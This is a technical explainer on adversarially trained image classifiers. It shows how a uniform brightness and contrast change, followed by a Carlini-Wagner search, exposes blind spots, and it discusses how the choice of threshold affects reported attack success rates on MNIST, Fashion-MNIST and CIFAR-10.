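# How brightness and contrast changes weaken adversarially trained image classifiers

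## Adversarial training and what it promises

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give the same answer when a picture's pixels are changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. It is the most widely studied defence of its kind, and researchers usually judge it by attacking the trained classifier on test pictures that were not used in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* that a mild, uniform change of contrast and brightness can remove most of such a classifier's resistance to attack without changing its accuracy. How this can happen depends on what the training optimises and around which pictures.

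A computer represents a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels is therefore a list of 784 numbers. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that turns such a list into one score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. The classifiers in this report are all neural networks, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the network correctly classifies a collection of labelled pictures.

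An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The size of the change is usually measured by the ℓ∞ distance (read "L-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 0.3 therefore allows brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3, but forbids changing even one pixel by 0.4. This limit is written ε (epsilon). All the images within ε of a picture form a box around it, in which each pixel can move up or down by up to ε independently of the rest.

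Normally trained networks fail badly inside that box. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier normally to 99.2% accuracy, then used a very simple attack to reduce its accuracy to 6.4%. A stronger attack reduced the accuracy of a normally trained classifier of small colour photographs from 95.2% to 3.5%.

### The training objective

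Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low score. Mädry and colleagues' version minimises the loss on the worst picture in the box:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is a picture and y its correct label. 𝒟 is the source the labelled pictures come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. θ stands for the network's weights. δ is the change to the picture, one number per pixel, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry. L is the loss.

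For fixed weights, the inner "max" selects the permitted change δ that does the most damage, which is exactly the attacker's problem. The outer "min" then selects the weights that make this worst damage as small as possible on average. A small worst-case loss is valuable because it limits the loss under every permitted change, including changes that no known attack would find. If the worst δ in the box cannot fool the network, no other δ in the box can fool it either.

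Training a real network only approximates the formula. It uses a finite training set drawn from 𝒟 in place of 𝒟 itself, and it estimates the inner maximum because nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attempt is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, whether raising that pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. One step is

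$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps, η is the step size, sgn keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, and Π clips any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

The loop starts from a random point in the box, takes a step, clips, and repeats. For digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Suppose a black pixel, with original value 0, starts at 0.12. If brightening it keeps raising the loss, it moves to 0.13, then 0.14, and reaches 0.30 after 18 steps. The next step would take it to 0.31, but clipping returns it to 0.30. Each step also moves every other pixel by 0.01 before clipping. This suits the ℓ∞ limit, which restricts only the largest change,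 so the attacker can move all 784 pixels by 0.3 without exceeding it.

Adversarial training runs this loop inside the ordinary training loop. For each batch of pictures, PGD attacks the current network, and the weights are then updated to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. By Danskin's theorem, such an update reduces the worst-case loss if the functions involved are smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum loss. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily. The network also has to be large enough, because small ones trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every picture.

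Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. When the same group replaced the loop with a single large step (the fast gradient sign method), their colour-photograph classifier scored 95.1% against single-step attacks but 0.0% against PGD, because it had learned to resist only a narrow family of changes. As evidence that PGD is not just a somewhat wider family, they reported that it reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures per dataset, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network which resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients, though this does not cover attacks that use no gradients.

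### Digits, clothes and photographs

Three collections of small pictures recur in this literature, each with ten categories:

- MNIST has handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, with ε = 0.3.
- Fashion-MNIST has grey pictures of clothing and shoes in the same format. Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.1, because a larger value cost the network too much accuracy.
- CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. (Image files commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, hence the fraction.)

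The limit for digits is nearly ten times the limit for photographs because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7, so the two are still easy to tell apart. Counting every pixel above 0.5 as ink would undo the attack on a digit made only of black and white, and adversarial training does produce fixed brightness cut-offs in the network's first layer. Such a cut-off wouldn't work on a photograph. The difference between a grey cat and the grey wall behind it may be well under 0.3, so a change of 0.3 could erase the cat.

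Even on digits, robustness has a limit, because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues therefore discounted an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, reasoning that the attack used must have been far too weak.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly before any adversarial change. Attack success rate is the share of those correctly labeled pictures for which an attack finds an adversarial example within the limit. Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, which equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

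Zhang and colleagues reported the first two rates for adversarially trained networks on unaltered test pictures. The last column here follows by arithmetic.

| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 88.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.1% | 6.4% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.0% | 37.9% | 54.0% |

The success rates for digits and clothing are not a fair comparison of the two networks, because the attacker was allowed perturbations three times as large on the digits.

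Every figure of this kind is also an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues got a lower bound for their digit classifier when they used a stronger attack. The network had 98.8% clean accuracy, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one random start, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 87.3% clean and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, well below the 54.0% in the table. These were the best results anyone had when the work appeared at a conference in 2018.

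Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack to make such numbers comparable, and described it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. On at least one network, the PGD variant with the usual loss overstated robust accuracy by 89 percentage points compared with the best of the four. Square Attack by itself brought robust accuracy below the published figure for all nine MNIST defences in the comparison, which shows that resisting gradient attacks is not enough to make a digit classifier robust.

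Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then built *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack and corrected whenever someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 it listed the method of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The best entry, a 2024 network trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that network first in June. A rival had seemed to reach 75.28%, but a PGD attack adapted to its unusual design lowered this to 73.10%.

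For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the usual limit is 4/255. In May 2026, the best robust accuracy in the model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the *RobustBench* software was 59.68%, from a network with 78.62% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Even the leading networks therefore misclassify roughly a fifth to a quarter of the photographs they would otherwise get right, because of changes that are hard to see. The basic training method has not changed much. The four ImageNet networks at the centre of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained against PGD, with three steps per picture.

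Robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench entries with ordinary networks of the same design. The robust networks were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, where 41 of them had an exact match, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

### Certificates

An attack can show that a network fails, but ruling out failure takes a certificate, which is a proof for one input that no change within a stated size alters the classifier's answer. One common method goes through the network layer by layer and computes the lowest and highest value each unit could take under any allowed change. If the lowest possible score for the right category is above the highest possible score for every other, the input is certified. The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones because they allow combinations of values that no actual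 picture produces. The method can therefore fail to certify a picture even when no allowed change would alter the answer, so the share of certified pictures is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

For a network trained for certification, the two bounds can nearly meet. One such CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, a gap of only 0.4 percentage points. However, its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the leader.

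### What the training covers

The promise of adversarial training is that if a picture comes from the same source as the training pictures and the network classifies it correctly, the network will also classify correctly every image within ε of it. The training works on boxes around the training pictures, while the published robust accuracy is measured on boxes around different pictures from the same collection, the test pictures. Whether robustness carries over from one set to the other has to be measured, because no theorem guarantees it, and the CIFAR-10 results show how much can be lost. Zhang and colleagues started from this gap. They noted that a valid picture may lie in a region where the training set has few examples, and that the training gives no particular reason to expect robustness there.

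Suppose someone makes a test digit slightly greyer. The greyer digit may well lie inside the original's box, where the network should label it correctly. But an attacker who starts from the greyer digit has a new box, centred on that digit, and the promise does not cover the part of it that lies outside the old box. This matters on MNIST because the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under attack drops sharply soon after the limit passes 0.3.

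## The scale-and-shift transformation and the attack that follows it

Zhang and colleagues use this change of starting point in what they call a blind-spot attack. They change the contrast and brightness of every test picture using the same two constants, then search around each altered picture for an adversarial example. They define a blind spot as a region of valid pictures that the network still classifies correctly, but where it had little training data and is not robust. Unlike an earlier attack by Yang Song and colleagues, which also beat adversarially trained networks, the blind-spot attack does not need a generative model (a network that produces new images) to make its pictures.

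### The transformation

Each pixel x of a test picture becomes

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

The scale factor α sets the contrast and is 1 or slightly less. The offset β sets the brightness and is 0 or slightly more. Both are the same for every pixel of every picture.

The formula's effect depends on how the pixels are stored. Zhang and colleagues store them from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, so mid-grey is 0. Multiplying by 0.7 then moves every pixel towards mid-grey, raising black to −0.35 and lowering white to 0.35. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the same multiplication would leave black at 0 and dim white to 0.7. Anyone repeating the experiment on the 0 to 1 scale has to convert the formula first.

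For the conversion, let u be the pixel's value on the 0 to 1 scale, so that x = u − ½. Substituting this and adding ½ back at the end gives

$$u' = \alpha\left(u - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \beta + \tfrac{1}{2} = \alpha u + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \beta$$

Black (u = 0) becomes (1 − α)/2 + β, and white (u = 1) becomes (1 + α)/2 + β, so the gap between them changes from 1 to α. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, black becomes a fairly dark grey at 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, while white stays at 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.0.

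Applying the converted formula to each setting that Zhang and colleagues tried on the networks of the Mądry type gives these values, all on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Dataset | α | β | New black level | New white level | Largest pixel displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (unaltered) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MNIST | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| MNIST | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
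| MNIST | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| MNIST | 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.95 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The last column repeats the new black level because black pixels start at 0 and no other pixel moves further than they do.

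Whenever β is not zero, it equals (1 − α)/2. The formula then simplifies to u′ = αu + (1 − α), which blends the image with plain white. When β = 0, the image is blended with mid-grey instead. Both datasets show bright objects on a black background, so blending with white brightens the background but leaves the brightest parts of the object unchanged. (1 − α)/2 is also the largest possible β, since a larger value would push white above 1. The settings include no negative β, so they never dim the object while keeping the background black.

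Zhang and colleagues chose the range of α with ε in mind, and in both datasets the lowest α is 1 − ε. The largest displacement in the table is therefore 0.30 for digits and 0.10 for clothing, the same as the ε used in training, so every transformed picture lies inside or on the edge of the box around its original.

Before attacking, Zhang and colleagues check that every pixel of x′ stays within the valid range and that the network remains accurate on the transformed pictures. Accuracy held up, as it should for an adversarially trained network on pictures within that range. On MNIST, it stayed between 98.1% and 98.5%, compared with 98.2% on the unaltered digits. On Fashion-MNIST, it stayed between 86.1% and 86.4%, compared with 86.1% on the unaltered pictures.

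They transformed only the two greyscale datasets. They attacked the CIFAR-10 photographs without transforming them, arguing that about half of the test images already lie in blind spots.

### The transformed picture is not adversarial

The network classifies the transformed image x′ as well as it classifies the original, and a person can still read the digit, so x′ is not an adversarial example. The values of α and β don't depend on the network's weights or on the particular picture, although later researchers did use gradients to search for them. A scanner with a slightly different exposure setting might produce much the same image. The network's accuracy drops only after the attacker adds a further change, computed separately for each picture.

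Zhang and colleagues treat x′ as a new natural image and measure the adversarial change from x′. They acknowledge that this puts the attack outside adversarial training's threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker may do. That threat model allows a small change to a given picture, but here the attacker also chooses the picture.

The extra freedom matters most for dark pixels. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the background of a digit becomes 0.30, and an attacker with a limit of 0.3 can raise it to 0.60. Adversarial training on digits never raises a black pixel above 0.30. The rule for counting successes determines whether the attacker should get the full 0.3 on a picture with only 70% of its original contrast.

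### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. For their search around x′, Zhang and colleagues instead used an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016) published versions of this attack for three measures of distance, including ℓ∞, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack programs, calls PGD a fixed-budget attack and Carlini and Wagner's a minimum-norm attack.

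Starting from a transformed picture x′ with correct label y, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that the network misclassifies } x'+\delta \text{ and } x'+\delta \text{ is a valid image}$$

Gradient descent can't work with the condition "misclassifies" directly, because it is either true or false and gives no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a quantity that falls gradually to zero as the network approaches a wrong answer. Let Zᵢ be the network's raw score for category i, before any conversion to probabilities. When any wrong answer will do, the quantity is

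$$f(z) = \max\left(Z_y(z) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(z),\ 0\right)$$

Here f is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories. If a picture of a 7 scores 8.0 as a 7 and its next highest score is 5.5 as a 9, then f is 2.5. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal. Carlini and Wagner's formula is for attacks that aim at one chosen wrong category. The version here appears in *attack_cw.py*, a public implementation of the ℓ∞ attack, and it fits the experiment because Zhang and colleagues count any change of answer as a success.

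Carlini and Wagner had compared seven candidates for f. The lead in raw scores worked best, and the worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had used. Its slope was about half a million times smaller at the original picture than at the nearest adversarial example. An attack has to weigh the loss against the size of the change, and no fixed weight can suit both pictures.

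The search works badly if it minimises c·f(x′ + δ) + ‖δ‖∞, where the constant c sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a small change. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so the distance term restrains only that pixel. Suppose pixel A has changed by 0.50 and pixel B by 0.49. The distance term reduces the change in A, but f can still push B up to 0.51. On the next step, the distance term reduces the change in B and leaves A free to rise. Carlini and Wagner found that the search soon got stuck oscillating like this.

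They solved the problem with a temporary limit τ (tau) for all pixels, and a penalty on every pixel that exceeds it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c \cdot f(x'+\delta) + \sum_i \max\left(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0\right)$$

Now A and B both add to the penalty whenever both are above τ. The limit τ starts at 1, which no pixel's change can exceed, so at first the search can return any adversarial example. If it finds one with every pixel's change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and starts the next round from that image. Otherwise it stops. As a shortcut, when the largest change is already well below τ, *attack_cw.py* lowers τ to that change before multiplying by 0.9.

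With the shortcut, the first round of a search might find an adversarial example with a largest change of 0.42, which makes the next limit 0.378. The second round finds one at 0.36, which makes the limit 0.324, and the third finds one at 0.31, which makes it 0.279. If the fourth round finds nothing under 0.279, the attack returns the example at 0.31. This picture would not count as a success at a threshold of 0.3, even though the attack found an adversarial example.

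The constant c should be just large enough for the attack to succeed. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with straight-line distance, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary, because the search moved quickly towards a wrong answer without keeping the distance small. The ℓ∞ attack therefore starts with a very small c, doubles it after each failure, and stops when c exceeds a fixed limit.

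The result also has to be a valid image. PGD clips pixels that leave the valid range, but clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and adjust w, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. The code for a related attack, *l0_attack.py* in Carlini (2016), uses tanh(w)/2, which gives pixels from −0.5 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' scale may come from this code.

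The attack returns one distance per picture, which is enough to judge that picture at any threshold. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) lists this as a general advantage of minimum-norm attacks, since researchers can choose the threshold after the attack has run. This suits the blind-spot experiment, where Zhang and colleagues report results at two thresholds for every transformed set. The choice of threshold can also change how networks rank. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) moved the ℓ∞ threshold away from its standard value in *Adversarial Frontiers*, all ten ImageNet networks in their comparison shifted by at least two places.

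As with any attack, though, the distance is only the smallest that the search managed to find, and the true minimum may be lower.

### Why not PGD?

Zhang and colleagues preferred the Carlini-Wagner attack to PGD because, in their experience, it generally found smaller adversarial changes. They give no figures for this, and Carlini and Wagner's own results show only a modest advantage for ℓ∞. Against a normally trained MNIST network, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.13 when the target was the easiest wrong digit. An older method similar to PGD (the same repeated signed steps, without the random start) needed 0.14. On CIFAR-10, again with the easiest target, the older method needed a smaller change than Carlini-Wagner, 0.0078 against 0.0092.

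There is better evidence for the digit classifier that Zhang and colleagues attacked, which its makers had released for a public contest. *MNIST Challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) documents the contest with a leaderboard of attacks on the unaltered test digits. On that leaderboard, 100-step PGD reduces the network's accuracy to 92.52% with a single run and to 89.62% with 50 random starts. The figures that Zhang and colleagues report for the same network work out at 88.7%, so their attack was at least a little stronger than PGD with 50 starts.

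A more serious worry is that the attack could be weak on ordinary digits and strong on greyer ones, which would make the transformation look more harmful than it is. The best attack submitted to the leaderboard before the contest closed in 2022 reduced accuracy to 88.00%, equivalent to a success rate of about 10.4%. Zhang and colleagues' success rate of 9.7% is close to that, so their baseline on unaltered digits is sound.

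Later results don't support a general preference for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Cinà and colleagues gave each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per picture, and scored it by how close it came to the smallest changes that any attack found. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5%, among the worst. A version of PGD that sets its own step size scored 97.5% when they ran it at a series of limits on the size of the change to find the lowest one that worked. The cap on passes explains some of the gap, since the Carlini-Wagner attack uses much of its computation to find c. Carlini and Wagner had allowed 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c when they compared their loss functions.

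### Two starting points

A gradient attack can fail even when adversarial examples are close by. If small changes to a picture have little or no effect on the loss, the gradient there is zero or close to it, and the search has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The fixed brightness cut-offs in the MNIST network's first layer may cause it, because a unit that outputs zero for dark pixels also passes back a zero gradient for them. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by starting the search from two different places.

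One starting point is the picture plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Before any correction to keep pixels in range, about two thirds of them move by less than 0.2 and roughly one in eight moves by more than 0.3. The Carlini-Wagner attack can start there because τ begins at 1 and decreases later, but PGD with ε = 0.3 could not, because some pixels would already have moved by more than ε.

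The other starting point is a blank image with every pixel at 0 on Zhang and colleagues' scale, which is mid-grey and 0.5 away from pure black or white. A network assigns this image to one category, which is wrong for digits from the other nine. Most searches from here therefore begin with a misclassified image and move it closer to the original picture while trying to keep it misclassified. Because they start away from the original, they don't depend on the gradient right beside it.

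### The full procedure

For one choice of constants, the attack runs as follows:

1. Choose α and β, and compute x′ = αx + β for every test picture, with pixels from −0.5 to 0.5.
2. Check that every pixel of every x′ is still within that range.
3. Classify the transformed pictures, check that accuracy matches the accuracy on the originals, and set aside any that the network gets wrong.
4. For each remaining x′, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and run the Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ attack from there. Measure the distance from x′ to the adversarial example it finds.
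5. Run the attack again from the blank grey image, and keep whichever adversarial example is closer to x′.
6. Count a success if that distance is below the threshold, which is either ε or the stricter αε, and work out the attack success rate.

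## How to count a successful attack

The last step of the procedure compares a distance with a threshold, and a small change in the threshold can greatly change the success rate. On MNIST digits transformed with α = 0.9 and β = 0, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 75.2% at a threshold of 0.30 but only 15.2% at 0.27, with the same network and the same transformed digits.

Let z be the adversarial image that the search finds around the transformed picture x′. The network labels x′ correctly and z wrongly. Whether z counts as a success depends on how far it may lie from which picture:

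- Full threshold: z must be less than ε from the transformed picture, so ‖z − x′‖∞ < ε.
- Scaled threshold: z must be less than αε from the transformed picture, so ‖z − x′‖∞ < αε.
- Total displacement: z must be less than ε from the original picture, so ‖z − x‖∞ < ε.

Zhang and colleagues do not count by total displacement, but that is the distance adversarial training restricts, so it makes a useful comparison.

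### Why the threshold shrinks with the contrast

The only reason Zhang and colleagues give for the stricter threshold is that they have scaled the image by α. The full argument starts from an ideal classifier C that ignores contrast and brightness, so that it gives αx + β the same label as x for every picture x. Suppose someone adds a change δ to the picture before transforming it:

$$\alpha(x+\delta)+\beta \;=\; (\alpha x+\beta)+\alpha\delta \;=\; x'+\alpha\delta$$

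The left-hand side is a transformed version of x + δ, so C must give it the same label as x + δ. It follows that

$$C(x'+\alpha\delta)=C(x+\delta)$$

A change of δ to the original therefore has the same effect as a change of αδ to the transformed picture. If C resists every change up to ε at x, it resists the corresponding changes up to αε at x′, but this doesn't guarantee that it resists larger ones. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.7, the limit is 0.21.

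The same reasoning applies to straight-line distance, which also shrinks by a factor of α. For a network trained with that measure, Zhang and colleagues reduce the threshold from 2 to 1.8 when α is 0.9.

The equation also works in reverse, so a threshold of t on the transformed picture corresponds to a threshold of t/α on the original. Using the full 0.3 on a digit with α = 0.7 is like attacking the original digit with a limit of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which is more than the network was trained to resist. Using the full threshold therefore counts some successes that an attacker would also have against a perfectly contrast-invariant classifier.

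This table shows the consequences for the MNIST settings. The last two columns list the highest value an attacker can give a pixel that was black in the original image, which is also the largest possible total displacement.

| α | β | Full threshold, converted to the original digit | Highest value of a black pixel, full threshold | Highest value of a black pixel, scaled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
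| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

At α = 0.9 and β = 0, the full threshold is equivalent to 0.33 on the original digit. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network falls sharply just past 0.30, so the counting rule probably accounts for some of the 75.2%. The 15.2% at the scaled threshold is fairer to compare with the 9.7% on unaltered digits.

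### Room to darken the background

The two boxes don't quite correspond, because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. An attacker can only brighten the black background of an original digit. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the background rises to 0.30, and the attacker can then also darken it, to as low as 0.09 under the scaled threshold. Getting the same result by changing the original first would require a pixel value of −0.3, which no image can have. The equation for C covers only valid images, so it doesn't rule out these adversarial examples.

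The scaled threshold is still fair despite this extra freedom, because a simple classifier can meet it. A defender who knows the two constants can subtract 0.30 from every pixel of an incoming image, divide by 0.7, clip the result to between 0 and 1, and pass it to the original network. Every image within 0.21 of x′ then becomes a valid image within 0.3 of x, so this classifier is exactly as robust on the transformed digits at 0.21 as the network is on the original digits at 0.3. The task is therefore no harder, and any rise in the true success rate at the scaled threshold reflects something the network failed to learn.

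Some experimental evidence also suggests that the attacker's room to change pixels matters less than one might expect. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, adversarially trained networks on altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found large differences in robustness between the versions. One possible cause was that pixels near black or white leave the attacker less room. To test this, they let the attack push pixel values outside the valid range, which gave it equal room on every version. The differences in robustness did not change as they would have if room were the cause.

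Contrast invariance implies the scaled threshold, but a network can withstand larger perturbations. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of MNIST with the same formula that Zhang and colleagues use when β is 0, then trained and tested networks on the result with ε kept at 0.3. For scale factors between 0.93 and 0.97, the networks withstood the attack on 94.6% to 95.5% of digits. When they rounded every pixel to pure black or white before reducing the contrast, the figure was at least 98.5%, even with scale factors as low as 0.79. So networks can withstand the attack on most digits at the full threshold and these contrasts, at least if they have trained on them. Mądry and colleagues trained their network only on digits at their original contrast.

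### One digit under the three rules

An idealised digit has a background of exactly 0 and strokes of exactly 1. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, the background becomes 0.30 and the strokes stay at 1. The full threshold is 0.30 and the scaled threshold is 0.21.

Suppose the network misreads the three images in this table. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the attacker changed every background pixel by the same amount and every stroke pixel by the same amount. A real attack would vary the change from pixel to pixel.

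| Background in z | Strokes in z | Distance from x′ | Distance from x | Full threshold | Scaled threshold | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | success | failure | failure |
| 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.48 | success | success | failure |
| 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.15 | success | success | success |

Undoing the transformation turns the image with a background of 0.55 into one with a background of 0.36 and strokes of 0.71. This differs from the original digit by 0.36, which is more than the network was trained to resist, so a contrast-invariant network could have made the same mistake.

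The image with a background of 0.48 turns into one with a background of 0.26 and strokes of 0.79, which is within 0.3 of the original digit. If the network resists every change of that size to the original, it reads this version correctly and the transformed version wrongly. Its robustness has therefore not carried over to lower contrast, which is the failure the blind-spot experiment is meant to detect.

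In the image with a background of 0.12, the attacker has darkened the background most of the way back to black. The resulting image is closer to the original digit than x′ is, and an ordinary attack starting from the original could have found it, so the transformation exposed a weakness the classifier already had.

With these constants, the transformation alone moves the background by 0.30, so counting by total displacement leaves no room to brighten it.

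### The lowest contrast any classifier can handle

Lowering the contrast loses no information if the pixel values are stored precisely, because anyone who knows α and β can recover the original image. Ding and colleagues prove that a reversible change like this does not affect the best achievable clean accuracy. It can still change the robustness of the classifier that achieves that accuracy, because it can bring images from different categories closer together.

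They give an artificial example in which every pixel is random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. In one version of the task, the category depends on whether the first pixel is above ½. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.1 can cross that boundary only when the first pixel is within 0.1 of ½, which is true of 20% of pictures. In the other version, the category depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above ½. With 784 random pixels, the average is nearly always close to ½, and their formula gives the same attacker a success rate of at least 96%. A reversible rearrangement turns one task into the other, and a perfect classifier exists for both.

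Contrast reduction brings pictures together in a simpler way, and under the full threshold it eventually makes robustness impossible. Take digits with only two levels, so that the transformed background and strokes differ by exactly α. An attacker can brighten the background by α/2 and darken the strokes by α/2, which turns the whole picture a single shade of grey. This needs a change of α/2 per pixel, so it is within the limit whenever

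$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\le\varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha\le 2\varepsilon$$

Any classifier is then reduced to guessing, as it is at full contrast when ε is 0.5, a case that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also mention. For MNIST, with ε = 0.3, this happens once α falls to 0.6. For Fashion-MNIST, with ε = 0.1, it happens at 0.2. (If a change has to be strictly below ε to count, α has to be slightly lower still.)

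The scaled threshold does not impose this ceiling. The attacker still needs a perturbation of size α/2 but is allowed only αε, so the attack works only if ε is at least 0.5, whatever the value of α.

Zhang and colleagues used α values no lower than 0.7 for digits and 0.9 for clothing, which are too high for an attacker to erase the picture. But at α = 0.7, an attacker who uses the full threshold can come close. On an original two-level digit, a change of 0.3 reduces the gap between strokes and background from 1 to 0.4, leaving 40% of the contrast. On the transformed digit, the same change reduces the gap from 0.7 to 0.1, leaving about 14%. A change of 0.21 reduces it to 0.28, which is again 40%.

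The choice between the scaled and full thresholds determines whether a classifier can find ink by counting every pixel above one fixed level. Under the scaled threshold, attacked background pixels in the MNIST settings never rise above 0.51, and attacked strokes never fall below 0.64. A cut-off at 0.58 would therefore separate ink from background correctly in every two-level digit at every setting, including the original one. Under the full threshold, the background can reach 0.60 with α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, while the strokes can fall to 0.55 with α = 0.7 and β = 0. A pixel at 0.58 could then be either, so no fixed cut-off works for all the settings, and the classifier would have to adjust to each picture.

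Even at full contrast, a limit of 0.3 allows large changes to a digit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes MNIST digits that a group of people and a robust network labeled differently after changes within the limits the network was built to withstand. It can therefore be wrong to assume that every image within the limit keeps its original label. The risk is greater for a low-contrast digit, because the same limit is a larger fraction of the difference between ink and background.

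The later tests on darkened and low-contrast photographs also keep ε fixed, so they too become harder as contrast falls.

### Does a greyer digit deserve its own box?

The ordinary attack was already allowed to find any image within ε of the original picture x. If the network resists every change up to ε at x, then every adversarial example for x′ must lie more than ε from x. The blind-spot attack's additional successes therefore all lie more than ε from x, except for any that the ordinary attack missed.

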